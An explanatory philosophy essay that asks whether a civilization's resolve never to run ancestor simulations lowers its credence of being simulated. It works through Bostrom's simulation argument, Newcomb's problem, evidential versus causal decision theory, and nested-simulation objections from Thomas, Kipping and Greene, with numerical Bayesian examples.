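# Does resolving never to run ancestor simulations lower the odds that we are simulated?

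## The simulation argument and Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument concludes that at least one of three claims is true: civilizations like ours almost never become able to simulate their own past in detail, those that become able almost never do it, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. The second claim depends on what civilizations choose, and ours may one day have that choice. Some writers have therefore asked whether a firm decision never to run such simulations would give us reason to think that we do not live in one. Their reasoning resembles a well-known answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about acts that indicate a good outcome without causing it.

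### Three alternatives and a formula

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts from the idea of an ancestor simulation: a computer simulation of a civilization's past, or a variant of it, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. He uses "posthuman" for a civilization that has acquired most of the technology that physical law and its supplies of matter and energy allow. Nothing in the argument depends on how long that takes. At least one of these propositions, he argues, must be true:

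1. Almost no civilization at our level of development reaches the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

The argument needs an assumption from the philosophy of mind that Bostrom calls substrate-independence. On this assumption, a mind does not have to run on biological neurons, and a computer carrying out the right processes would have experiences too. He takes this as given while admitting that some philosophers dispute it. He needs only a fairly weak version, that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, for instance synapse by synapse, would in fact produce experience. A reader who rejects even this version can reject the argument, since on that view nobody in the simulations would have experiences.

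Bostrom also makes an empirical claim about computing power. He estimates that the mental activity of everyone who has ever lived amounts to between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, assuming 100 billion people living 50 years each. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on designs already understood, might perform 10^42 operations a second, so it could simulate all of human mental history in about a millionth of a second at most. The simulators would only have to reproduce enough of the universe to keep the people inside from noticing anything wrong.

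The share of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

simulated share = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach the posthuman stage. Of the civilizations that do reach it, f_I is the fraction that want to run ancestor simulations or have some members with both the wish and the means to do so. N is the average number of simulations that an interested civilization runs. The 1 in the denominator stands for a civilization's own unsimulated history.

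Suppose that f_P × f_I is 0.01, so that one civilization in a hundred both survives and simulates, and that N is 1,000. A hundred civilizations then produce a hundred ground-level histories and a thousand simulated ones. If all the histories contain equally many people, the simulated share is 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. Expressed as odds, this share is 10 to 1, and in general the odds are f_P × f_I × N. With a million simulations per interested civilization, they would be 10,000 to 1. Since Bostrom thinks N would be enormous, the share can stay low only if f_P or f_I is very close to zero, which is how he arrives at his three alternatives.

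If no civilization runs simulations, f_I is zero and so is the simulated share, however many civilizations survive. But f_I describes all posthuman civilizations, and ours would be at most one of them. If 1,000 of 10,000 human-level civilizations become posthuman and 100 of those run a thousand simulations each, the odds that we are simulated are again 10 to 1. If ours is one of the hundred and abstains, the odds fall to 9.9 to 1 and the simulated share falls from 90.9% to 90.8%. Removing our own simulations from the total therefore hardly matters. Our abstention should change our beliefs much only if it is evidence about what other civilizations do.

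Nearly all the other civilizations would also have to abstain. Bostrom considers two ways this might happen. Advanced civilizations might all conclude that running ancestor simulations is wrong because of the suffering inside them, though they would also need to stop every dissenter with enough computing power. They might instead all lose the desire to run them. On his website, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom answers a later suggestion that civilizations would hold back for fear of having their own simulation shut down. He replies that if even a tiny fraction went ahead, most people like us could still be simulated.

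Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed out in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that the formula wrongly treats civilizations as if they all had the same number of people before the posthuman stage. For example, suppose one civilization dies out after 1,000 billion people have lived in it, while another becomes posthuman after only 1 billion and simulates its history 100 times. The formula gives a simulated share of 50/51, or 98%. Counting people gives 100 billion simulated and 1,001 billion unsimulated, so the share is actually about 9%. Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs, either of which restores the three alternatives. One is to assume that civilizations that never simulate much are not astronomically more populous than those that do (a factor of a million would still be harmless). The other is to count only people at our own stage of history, such as those born close to the invention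 of the first one-megahertz processor. Neither repair makes our own civilization's choice count for more, and the simple formula is good enough for what follows.

### From a share to a credence

The share of observers who are simulated is a fact about the world, and we need a further principle to get from it to a credence, the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a person's evidence supports. Under Bostrom's "bland indifference principle", if we knew that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences were simulated, and had no information suggesting that our own experiences are more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, our credence that we are simulated should be x. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. Someone who knows that 30% of the population carries the sequence, and who has not been tested, should be 30% confident of carrying it, even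 if the people who carry it lead quite different lives.

He also argues that if nearly everyone is simulated and everyone bets that they are, nearly everyone will win. The philosopher Brian Weatherson accepts the rest of the argument but rejects this step.

The bland principle follows from a stronger one that Bostrom defends elsewhere, the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which one should reason as if one were a random member of the observers who actually exist. The stronger principle also covers cases in which we are unsure how many observers there are, or of what kinds. The bland principle can't be used to determine which hypothesis about the world is true. It only sets how confident we should be that we are simulated given the share of observers who are simulated, and we do not know that share.

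News about our own civilization could therefore alter our credence in two ways. It could be evidence about f_P or f_I, which would change our estimate of the share. Or it could show that we have a feature that is more or less common among simulated people than among people at the ground level, which is the sort of information the principle excludes. A civilization's decision about simulations might be either kind of news.

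### What Bostrom concludes, and the remark of 2006

Bostrom's argument, if it works, shows that one of the three alternatives holds but not which one, so he does not conclude that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes to him a 2005 estimate of about 20% for the hypothesis that we are simulated. Bostrom (2009) corrected a critic who thought he was arguing for that hypothesis, and wrote that he believed it was probably false. Most recently, Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but generally declines to give a figure, partly because a figure would suggest more precision than he has.

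Bostrom has been more definite about what would change his mind. In a 2006 New Scientist article, he wrote that we could learn that we live in a simulation if the simulators told us. Failing that, we could conclude it with a high degree of confidence if we were ever about to switch on our own ancestor simulations, because this would be "very strong evidence against the first two propositions". His 2003 paper gives an earlier version of this argument. A civilization in that position has survived to the posthuman stage and wants to run simulations. Unless it has some reason to think itself exceptional, it should suppose that many others have done the same, which leaves only the third alternative. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has since urged caution about this inference.

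In 2013, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong asked whether refusing to run simulations would be evidence that we are not in one, if switching them on would be evidence that we are. Greene says in passing in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that the probability that one lives in an ancestor simulation goes up if one decides to create some and down if one decides not to.

Refusing to run simulations does not have exactly the opposite effect of running them, because either choice shows that the civilization has survived long enough to make it. That survival counts equally against the first alternative in both cases. Bostrom observes that coming close to technological maturity with no clear danger ahead would make the second and third alternatives both more likely. So a civilization could become more confident that it is simulated as it approached the decision, then less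 confident on deciding to refuse, and might end up either more or less confident than it was at first.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes: a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed what the player will do, and has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the guess was that the player would take that box alone. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, and that the player knows all this.

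| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence about outcomes. It weights the value of each outcome by its probability given the act, and recommends the act with the highest total. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does this calculation for a predictor who is right 95% of the time. By the same method, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box.

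Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act one expects to have the best effects, ignoring what the act merely indicates. Let p be the player's credence, before choosing, that the opaque box is full. The choice cannot change what is already in the box, so the causal theorist uses the same p for both acts. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the causal theorist takes both boxes.

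According to Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, causal decision theory recommends improving the world one is in, while evidential decision theory recommends giving oneself good news about it. The second policy seems irrational to causal theorists. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, objected that it amounts to "managing the news" about matters beyond one's control. Schwarz supports the causal side with the example of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the player to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the player knows the advice without hearing it.

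One-boxers reply that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the first group did not get rich by choosing well, since the million was already in the box when they chose. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the same conflict arises without a predictor in a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, two prisoners who know they think alike but cannot communicate. In Schwarz's version, each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice he does. They serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight years. A prisoner who confesses should therefore expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0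 = 4 years, and one who stays silent should expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years. Evidential decision theory favors silence, while causal decision theory favors confessing because it shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does.

This models the simulation case more closely than the two boxes do. The inference requires that civilizations facing the same decision about ancestor simulations tend to decide alike, so that our choice is evidence of what others chose, including any that might be simulating us. It doesn't require anyone to have predicted our choice.

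### Three questions about the resolution

The two camps in Newcomb's problem disagree about what the player should do. But members of either camp who see a player take only the opaque box should become 99% confident that it is full, and neither camp thinks that taking the box puts money in it.

The same separation applies to the resolution, meaning a civilization's policy, adopted and kept, of never running ancestor simulations. It raises three questions:

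- **Should learning of the resolution change our credence that we are simulated?** This is a question about evidence, and it turns on how our choice is related to the choices of other civilizations. A causal decision theorist can answer yes.
- **Does resolving affect whether we are simulated?** This is a question about causes, and a yes to the question about evidence does not settle it.
- **Does either the evidence or the effect give us a reason to resolve?** Here the choice between the two decision theories matters, and so does what we want.

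Newcomb's problem assumes that the player wants the million, but the simulation argument doesn't assume that we want to live at the ground level. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that we may hope to be simulated, because that would make it less likely that almost every civilization like ours fails before the posthuman stage. He added that if simulators tend to shut a simulation down before its people reach that stage, we should instead hope for the second alternative, in which almost nobody runs ancestor simulations.

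## The argument that refusing is evidence

The LessWrong contributor who raised the question in 2013 imagined a future civilization that can run conscious simulations of its ancestors and is deciding whether to do so. Its people also wonder whether they are simulated themselves. The contributor asked whether they could use the decision as a form of "acausal control" over the probability that they are. Controlling something acausally means securing it through an act that is evidence of it but does not cause it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, for example, a prisoner who stays silent does not influence the twin's choice, but can expect the twin to stay silent too. Those who use the term would say that the prisoner acausally controls the twin's choice.

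When someone in the discussion asked for the question without that phrase, the contributor restated it: if we refuse to run ancestor simulations in order to make it as probable as possible that we are not in one, may we then be more confident that we are not? The new version is about evidence rather than control, although it keeps the motive for refusing.

### Premises and a rule

The contributor and those who agreed were relying on an argument of roughly this form:

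1. Our choice correlates with the choice of any civilization that might simulate us, because both weigh similar reasons.
2. If such civilizations refuse, fewer histories like ours are simulated.
3. So we are less likely to be simulated if we refuse than if we do not.

The contributor suggested that many advanced civilizations might refuse because they think it wrong to give conscious beings lives as hard as their ancestors' were, or because they want the acausal control itself. Bostrom says that evidence against the first two of his alternatives makes the third more likely, and conversely. By that principle, evidence that advanced civilizations refuse should make it less likely that we are simulated.

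How much less likely follows from Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × P(we refuse, if simulated) / P(we refuse, if at the ground level)

The fraction is the Bayes factor, which is the probability that we refuse if we are simulated divided by the probability that we refuse if we are not. A factor below 1 lowers the odds that we are simulated, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged.

### A worked example

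Suppose, using invented numbers, that a civilization like ours at the ground level has a 50% chance of running 1,000 simulations of histories like ours, and otherwise runs none. Suppose also that all histories contain equally many people and last long enough for them to face the same decision, and ignore simulations within simulations. On average, there are then 1,000 simulated civilizations for every two at the ground level, so the odds that we are simulated start at 500 to 1.

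Now suppose we refuse, as one of the two ground-level civilizations does. Every simulated civilization has simulators who chose to run simulations, so it refuses only if its choice differs from theirs. The match rate is the probability that the two choices are the same. At a match rate of 90%, 100 of the 1,000 simulated civilizations refuse. We could be any of those 100 or the one at ground level, so the odds that we are simulated are now 100 to 1. The rule gives the same answer, since 500 × 0.1/0.5 is 100.

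| Match rate | Odds of being simulated after refusing | Credence after refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 90% | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 99% | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 99.9% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

At a match rate of 50%, simulated civilizations refuse exactly as often as ground-level ones, so refusing is no evidence. At 90%, refusing lowers our credence that we are simulated by less than one percentage point. Refusing makes a large difference only when matching is near-perfect, and then a refusal would be very surprising. With a match rate of 99.9%, a civilization that starts with odds of 500 to 1 that it is simulated should be 99.8% confident that it will run the simulations, because it is probably simulated by people who did.

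The result is very different if we start with equal credence in two possible worlds. In one, a single ground-level civilization runs 1,000 simulations, and in the other it runs none. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our credence that we are simulated is just under 50%. If we refuse and the match rate is again 90%, that credence falls to 9%.

To see why, consider where the refusing civilizations are. In the 500-to-1 example, simulated and unsimulated refusers exist in the same world, and there are 100 of the former for each of the latter. We could be any of them, so their numbers count. In the example with two possible worlds, the unsimulated refuser has a world to itself, and that world gets half of our credence. The 100 simulated refusers are in the other world, where they and 901 other civilizations share the remaining half. Their part of it comes to about 5%. After we refuse, we therefore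 compare 50% with 5%, which gives odds of 10 to 1 that we are at the ground level. (Some philosophers reject the Self-Sampling Assumption for a rule that favors worlds with more observers. They would start at 500 to 1 in this case too.)

Much therefore depends on whether we think civilizations decide independently. If there are many of them and about half run simulations whatever the others do, most people like us are simulated, and our refusal does little to change that. But Bostrom says his second alternative requires strong convergence among advanced civilizations. Someone who takes such convergence seriously, sets aside the alternative on which almost nobody survives, and divides the rest of their credence evenly is close to the 50% starting point. For that person, our refusal would be substantial evidence that we are not simulated.

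### How alike would civilizations have to be?

One participant in the 2013 discussion objected that the correlation holds only for simulators extremely similar to us, since a very minor difference might lead a civilization to run simulations. This seems too strong, because the rule requires only that simulated civilizations refuse less often than those at the ground level. In the 500-to-1 example, a match rate of 60% gives a Bayes factor of 0.8, which lowers the odds to 400 to 1.

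That is not much. One participant in the same discussion said that a factor of 2, 5 or even 10 would not matter much, and another said that if the change were tiny enough, the sensible answer to the original question would be no. Whether a factor of 10 matters depends on the starting point. Someone who starts at 500 to 1 drops to 50 to 1 and is still 98% confident of being simulated, but someone who starts at even odds drops from 50% to 9%.

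We have some reason to expect a match rate above chance, because an ancestor simulation reproduces the simulators' own past or a variant of it. The simulated people therefore share much of their simulators' biology, history and moral traditions when they face the decision. Two civilizations that evolved on different planets would have less in common. But Bostrom allows that simulators might create many people very unlike their own ancestors. He finds it unclear how we could estimate the chance that our simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives. If simulated civilizations had so little in common with their simulators that they refused just as often as civilizations at the ground level, our choice would not be evidence about whether we are simulated.

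The strength of the evidence also depends on why we refuse. If we refuse only to gain evidence that we are not simulated, our reason would move only civilizations that had thought of the argument and accepted it. A critic in the discussion considered it very unlikely that most advanced societies would abstain on this basis, given the enormous variety of possible minds. A moral objection to the suffering in ancestor simulations might have wider appeal, but Bostrom doubts that it is obviously correct, because we tend to regard the human race's existence as good and it is not clear that creating another one would be wrong. If our refusal rests on a moral view that other civilizations would not share, it is weaker evidence about them.

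### Simulations that would be run anyway

Even if most civilizations refuse, the number of simulated histories may stay high. A participant pointed out that if only one civilization in a billion runs simulations, but each such civilization runs more than a billion of them, we are more likely than not to be simulated.

Suppose that one civilization in a billion runs a trillion simulations, so the odds that we are simulated start at 1,000 to 1. Almost every civilization at the ground level refuses to run them. If simulated civilizations make the same choice as their simulators 90% of the time, only a tenth of them refuse, and our refusal reduces the odds to 100 to 1. Refusing is therefore still evidence that we are not simulated, but we very probably are. The argument is weaker if the prolific simulators are curious about civilizations unlike their own. They might simulate typical histories,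 in which people nearly always refuse, and then our refusal would hardly change the odds.

A related problem is that a civilization may decide against simulations and still contain someone who runs them. The decision is therefore evidence that we are not simulated only to the extent that civilizations can enforce it. One critic thought that civilizations would need a fully effective way to prevent simulations from the moment they became possible.

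Even a small rate of failure to keep the resolution can leave the odds heavily in favor of our being simulated. In the earlier example, half of the ground-level civilizations choose to run 1,000 simulations each. Suppose the other half adopt the resolution, but one in twenty of them fails to keep it and also runs 1,000 simulations. Suppose too that the people in a simulation adopt the resolution if and only if their simulators did. For every twenty ground-level civilizations that adopt it, 1,000 simulated ones then adopt it too. When we learn that we have adopted the resolution, the odds that we are simulated are therefore 1,000 to 20, or 50 to 1, even though simulated civilizations match their simulators perfectly. The odds would fall to 1 to 1 only if no more than one resolution in a thousand failed.

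The calculation is the same whether a rogue breaks the resolution or a later generation repeals it. A resolution made today, long before anyone can run an ancestor simulation, is especially vulnerable to repeal. By 2002, the philosophical literature included the idea of restricting simulations so that people could remain confident they were real, along with the reply that no generation could be sure its successors would keep the ban. People might also not take the argument seriously until they had tried the technology, and by then billions of simulations would exist.

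The resolution as defined here has to be kept as well as adopted, and keeping it is better evidence than announcing it. If civilizations whose simulators broke such a resolution tend to break their own, each additional century that we keep ours should slightly lower the odds that we are simulated. Most of that evidence will come after the people who adopt the resolution now have died.

Another objection is that advanced civilizations could refuse to simulate their own past and still simulate invented worlds with conscious inhabitants, and we might be living in one of those. The contributor replied that the argument also applies to simulations of any world containing sentient beings, since our choice about those is evidence about other civilizations' choices. This is correct, but the resolution would then have to cover all such simulations. A civilization might well give up re-creating its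 ancestors' suffering, but giving up every simulation with conscious people in it, including pleasant ones, is a much greater sacrifice and presumably a rarer one.

Defenders of the narrower resolution can answer that many invented worlds would look artificial from inside. They might lack a coherent past, or their makers might show themselves. Our world's long and consistent history is therefore some evidence that we are not in such a simulation. Bostrom's reason for concentrating on ancestor simulations is that it is less clear that an indifference principle applies across observers with very different experiences. Neither point rules out invented worlds that closely resemble ours, and a resolution that covers only ancestor simulations provides less evidence about those.

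### When we already expect to refuse

If a civilization has long known that it would refuse to run ancestor simulations, it learns nothing when it finally refuses, so its credence that it is simulated should not change. This objection borrows from the "tickle" defense of evidential decision theory. Critics of the theory describe cases in which a hidden condition causes both a disease and an urge, or tickle, to do something harmless. People who act on the urge are more likely to have the disease, so the theory seems to imply that they should avoid a harmless act. Defenders reply that people who have already noticed the urge get no further evidence that they have the disease by acting on it, so the theory gives them no reason to hold back.

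In the example with two possible worlds and a match rate of 90%, a civilization that is unsure what it will do has a credence of about 50% that it is simulated, and refusing lowers this to 9%. Suppose instead that its people first study their own values and become 99% confident that they will refuse. If what they learn is evidence about being simulated only because it predicts their choice, their credence falls to 10% before they choose, and refusing lowers it by one more point. The total drop is the same, but most of it happens when they examine their values.

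This version of the objection concerns timing, but a stronger version holds that refusing may never be evidence at all. Suppose that civilizations decide alike only because they share certain values, and that ours knows exactly what its values are. Once we take those values into account, the choice they lead to gives us no further evidence about our simulators. Refusing against our own inclinations, just to gain evidence that we are not simulated, would therefore fail.

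How serious this objection is depends on how well a civilization can know itself in advance. The example of the urge concerns one person and one feeling, whereas a decision about ancestor simulations would presumably come out of politics, argument and perhaps centuries of changing moral opinion. Knowing a civilization's values would probably not be enough to predict the outcome. Civilizations may also get from reasons to decisions in similar ways. If so, people could learn something about other civilizations from our decision even if they already knew all our reasons for it. The objection is stronger against a resolution adopted only to gain evidence. People considering such a resolution would already know their motive, and would have to show that adopting it gave them evidence that the motive alone had not.

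### The same reasoning in favor of simulations

A later post on LessWrong used the inference for the opposite purpose. Its author suggested that future civilizations could build simulations to provide the pleasant afterlife many people hope for. The simulated people would be new individuals, not copies of anyone. They would live and die in a world like ours, then move to another part of the simulation, where they would meet the people they had lost and live for an extremely long but finite time.

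The author argued that if our civilization set out to build such simulations, we should become more confident that we are in one and that an afterlife awaits us. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem would therefore have a selfish reason to help build them. Two-boxers would lack that reason, but even they should become more confident if they learned that a motivated group wanted to build the simulations, because a similar group may have succeeded in a world that simulates ours.

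The author illustrated this with a reader whose credence in being simulated starts at practically zero and rises to 1% when she hears of the simulation argument. It reaches 4% when she sees people raising money for the project and lobbying governments, 20% when the simulations are ready but not yet switched on, and 50% when they are running. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how gradually the evidence might accumulate. A commenter replied that nothing we do can make our world simulated if it is not. That objection applies to the causal claim but not to the evidential one.

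Another commenter noticed a problem that arises if simulations include an afterlife. If most simulated people spend a few decades in a world like ours and then millions of years in paradise, a randomly chosen moment of their experience would almost certainly be in paradise. We are not in paradise, which might suggest that such simulations are rare. The answer has to be that we should compare ourselves only with people having our kind of experiences, and these include everyone in the first stage of such a simulation, however long the afterlife lasts.

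As far as being simulated is concerned, anyone who accepts the argument for refusing must also accept this one. On either hypothesis, the probability that we refuse and the probability that we run simulations add up to 1. So if simulated civilizations are less likely than ground-level ones to refuse, they must be more likely to run simulations. At a match rate of 90% in the 500-to-1 example, refusing lowers the odds that we are simulated to 100 to 1, and running simulations raises them to 900 to 1.

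The afterlife proposal also assumes that simulators tend to be alike in generosity. Without that assumption, our running simulations may be evidence that we are simulated, but our giving simulated people an afterlife is not evidence that we have one. A skeptic could reasonably think that civilizations are much more alike in whether they run simulations than in whether they are kind. Refusing to run simulations might still leave our credence that we are simulated above its present level, because reaching the decision would itself be evidence that civilizations survive long enough to make it. But running and refusing must move our credence in opposite directions from where it stood just before the decision, or not move it at all.

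In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) rejects the common belief that running simulations ourselves must increase the odds that we are in one. If he is right, refusing to run them would not necessarily lower those odds.

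## Whether the choice is evidence, and in which direction

Thomas asks us to imagine that we discover a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulations of whole worlds, or that we are about to run that many ourselves. Bostrom's 2006 remark, which Greene accepts, implies that either case should make us confident that we are simulated, because it would suggest that many civilizations run simulations.

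Thomas replies that this reasoning assumes our surroundings are evidence about the ground level. If we are simulated, the laboratory is simulated too, and is little evidence of how many people live at the ground level or how many simulations they run.

Thomas then applies the odds rule. Finding a laboratory that runs simulations raises the odds that we are simulated only if simulated people are more likely to find one than people at the ground level are. If 2% of each group find one, the odds don't change, however many simulations the laboratory runs. He sees no reason why simulated people should be much more likely to find one.

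A defender of Bostrom could argue that resolving never to run ancestor simulations is evidence that we are not simulated. Every ancestor simulation comes from a civilization that went on to run one, while many unsimulated civilizations may never do so. A faithful copy of the simulators' history would therefore tend to include running simulations too. This argument works only if the simulators let the copy run that long.

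### Expected ratios and the reference class

Thomas's objection is surprising because his paper mainly argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. His argument uses the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, on the assumption that we are unsimulated. It counts only people in a chosen reference class, which he provisionally takes to be those living on minor variants of 21st-century Earth.

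In Thomas's example, if we are at the ground level, there is a 90% chance that nobody simulates people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people like us for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. He proves that the odds that we are simulated are therefore at least 10 to 1, provided that we have no further relevant evidence.

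Suppose we divide our credence into 110 equal parts. Nine go to being unsimulated in a world without simulations, and one goes to being unsimulated in a world with them. If the world with simulations has 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, then in that world we are 100 times more likely to be simulated than unsimulated, so the other 100 parts go to being simulated. The odds that we are simulated are therefore 100 to 10.

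Now suppose we find the laboratory. If we are at the ground level, we must be in the world with simulations, so the expected ratio rises from 10 to 100. The odds that we are simulated don't necessarily rise with it, because the laboratory is now part of our evidence. If it bears on whether we are simulated, the reference class should include only people who have also found a laboratory. One part of our credence goes to such people at the ground level. If only 5 of the 100 simulated parts go to people who find one, the odds fall to 5 to 1. The odds rise only if more than 10 of those parts do, which means that simulated people find a laboratory more often than the one in ten who find one at the ground level.

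### What follows for refusing

Thomas discusses finding and running simulations but not refusing to run them, so the conclusion here about refusing is an inference from his paper. If the two choices change our credence that we are simulated, they must change it in opposite directions, so refusing can lower it only if running would raise it. Thomas argues only that running need not raise it, which implies that refusing need not lower it.

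We can calculate the figures from the same 110 parts if we suppose that the one civilization in ten that runs simulations does so by choice. Whether a civilization's choice is evidence, and in which direction, depends on how many simulated civilizations decide to run simulations of their own.

| Share of simulated civilizations that decide to run | Odds of being simulated if we run | Odds if we refuse |
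|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 10% | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 50 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 90 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

The argument for refusing assumes we are in the lower half of this table, but there is a reason to think we belong in the top row.

### Simulations within simulations

The reason comes from Peter Lewis's *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument* (2013). (He is not the David Lewis who objected to managing the news.) Lewis thinks Bostrom's argument succeeds. But according to Thomas, Lewis also thinks that knowing our world contains many simulations could be powerful evidence that we are *not* simulated, because the vast majority of simulations plausibly do not contain many simulations themselves.

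In Thomas's illustration, one ground-level world runs 100 simulations, each of those runs 100 more, and the process stops there. That makes 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 worlds. All 10,000 worlds that run no simulations are simulated, as are 100 of the 101 that run some.

If we knew that the worlds were structured this way and had equally many people, the odds that we are simulated would start at 10,100 to 1. If we then ran simulations, the odds would fall to 100 to 1. If we refused, we could be certain that we are simulated, since the only unsimulated civilization runs simulations. In this case, refusing is evidence of being simulated and running simulations is evidence against it, although a civilization that runs them should still be 99% confident that it is simulated.

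The pattern holds for any number of levels. If the civilizations that run simulations average 100 each, there are 100 simulated worlds for every world that runs any, so fewer than one simulated world in a hundred can be running its own. The astronomer David Kipping reaches a matching result in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020). If every world that runs simulations runs λ of them, the share of worlds that run none approaches (λ − 1)/λ as the number of levels grows.

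This limits the match rate. In Thomas's illustration, all the simulators ran simulations, but only 100 of the 10,100 simulated civilizations did, so the match rate is about 1%. The examples in the previous section used rates of 90% or more, but they left out simulations within simulations. Rates that high are impossible if every civilization that chooses to run a thousand simulations succeeds.

### Which structure, and where in it

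In Thomas's illustration, we know the whole arrangement of worlds and are unsure only where in it we are. In reality, we also do not know whether anyone runs simulations, and our choice may be evidence about that too. Because we would expect refusal in a world where nobody simulates, refusing would in this respect be evidence against our being simulated, the opposite of its effect in the illustration.

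Kipping merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into a single hypothesis that there are no simulations, and gives it the same prior probability as a hierarchy of simulations within simulations. He concludes that we are slightly less than 50% likely to be simulated, but that starting to run simulations would make it very probable that we are, since the no-simulations hypothesis would then be false.

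Suppose we divide our credence equally between a world with no simulations and Thomas's hierarchy of 10,101 worlds, using the Self-Sampling Assumption. Our credence that we are simulated starts just under 50%. If we run simulations, it rises to 99%. If we refuse, it falls only to 49.7%. Refusing rules out our being in one of the 101 worlds that run simulations, but these are such a small part of the hierarchy that its overall probability hardly changes. Running simulations would be much stronger evidence than refusing because, on these assumptions, the chance that we would run them was only about half a percent.

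In Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, Bostrom called Kipping's equal priors "rather shaky", since one could just as well assign a probability of one third to each of Bostrom's own three alternatives. Those priors would change the starting credence but not the direction of the effect. With these two possibilities, refusing to run ancestor simulations lowers our credence that we are simulated unless we were already more than 99% sure that the hierarchy existed.

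The direction does change if civilizations of both kinds exist together. Suppose that half of ground-level civilizations run no simulations and each of the others starts a hierarchy like Thomas's. There are then 10,100 simulated civilizations for every two at ground level, so the odds that we are simulated start at 5,050 to 1. Refusing to run simulations raises the odds to 10,000 to 1, because 99% of simulated civilizations run none, compared with half of those at ground level. Running simulations lowers the odds to 100 to 1. Philosophers who consider worlds with more observers more likely get the same odds even when they are unsure which of the two arrangements is real.

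So refusing is evidence against being simulated if our main doubt is whether anybody runs simulations. It is evidence for being simulated if we are confident that somebody does and simulated civilizations refuse more often than unsimulated ones.

### Why a simulated civilization might run nothing

The inhabitants of the 10,000 worlds without simulations may have refused to run any, been unable to, or been stopped by their own simulators. Our refusal would be different evidence in each case.

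Inability is a serious possibility because all the computing ultimately takes place at the ground level. Kipping notes that if a civilization divides its computing power among λ simulations, each gets at most 1/λ of it, so there must be a last level whose inhabitants cannot simulate conscious beings. He credits the physicist Sean Carroll with noticing the awkward result that most worlds would be at this level. We would start by assuming that such simulations are possible and conclude that we probably live at a level where they are not. Kipping answers that people at the last level could still make very detailed simulations without conscious inhabitants, and so might believe that simulating conscious beings was possible.

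If most simulated civilizations are at the last level, where no further simulation can run, then failing to build a working ancestor simulation is evidence of being simulated. A civilization that has a working one and leaves it switched off knows that it is not at the last level. A resolution adopted today does not settle which level we are on, because we do not know whether we will ever be able to run ancestor simulations, and people at the last level could adopt the same resolution without learning that it was unnecessary. Its value as evidence depends on how often simulated people adopt it, which we cannot learn by counting simulations.

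Simulators might also intervene. Greene considers a program that ends each simulation just before its inhabitants switch on simulations of their own. Suppose that one of two ground-level civilizations runs 100 such simulations, and that 90 of the simulated civilizations decide to run simulations too. The odds that we are simulated start at 50 to 1. Deciding not to run simulations lowers the odds to 10 to 1, and deciding to run them raises the odds to 90 to 1. So many simulated civilizations can make the same decision as their simulators because the program ends them before they act on it. But a civilization that switched on its simulations and still existed would know that it was at the ground level.

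Harris makes a similar point about succeeding in running a simulation. An attempt made inside a simulation may fail because the computers at a lower level cannot support it, while an attempt at the ground level cannot fail for that reason. Success is therefore evidence against being in a simulation that prevents nesting, and evidence for being in one that allows it. Harris calls the overall effect equivocal unless we have reason to favor one kind, and thinks we do. Simulators who feared for their own computing resources, or for their own simulation, would have a motive to prevent nesting. If so, success would count against our being simulated, even though the decision to run a simulation had counted in favor.

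Greene mentions that simulators could also prevent simulated people from building simulations by altering their psychology so that they do not want to. He thinks simulators researching history would avoid this because it could make their results irrelevant to the question they were studying. If simulators did use this method, refusal would be more common among simulated people, and an unexplained lack of interest in ancestor simulations would be a reason to suspect that we are in one.

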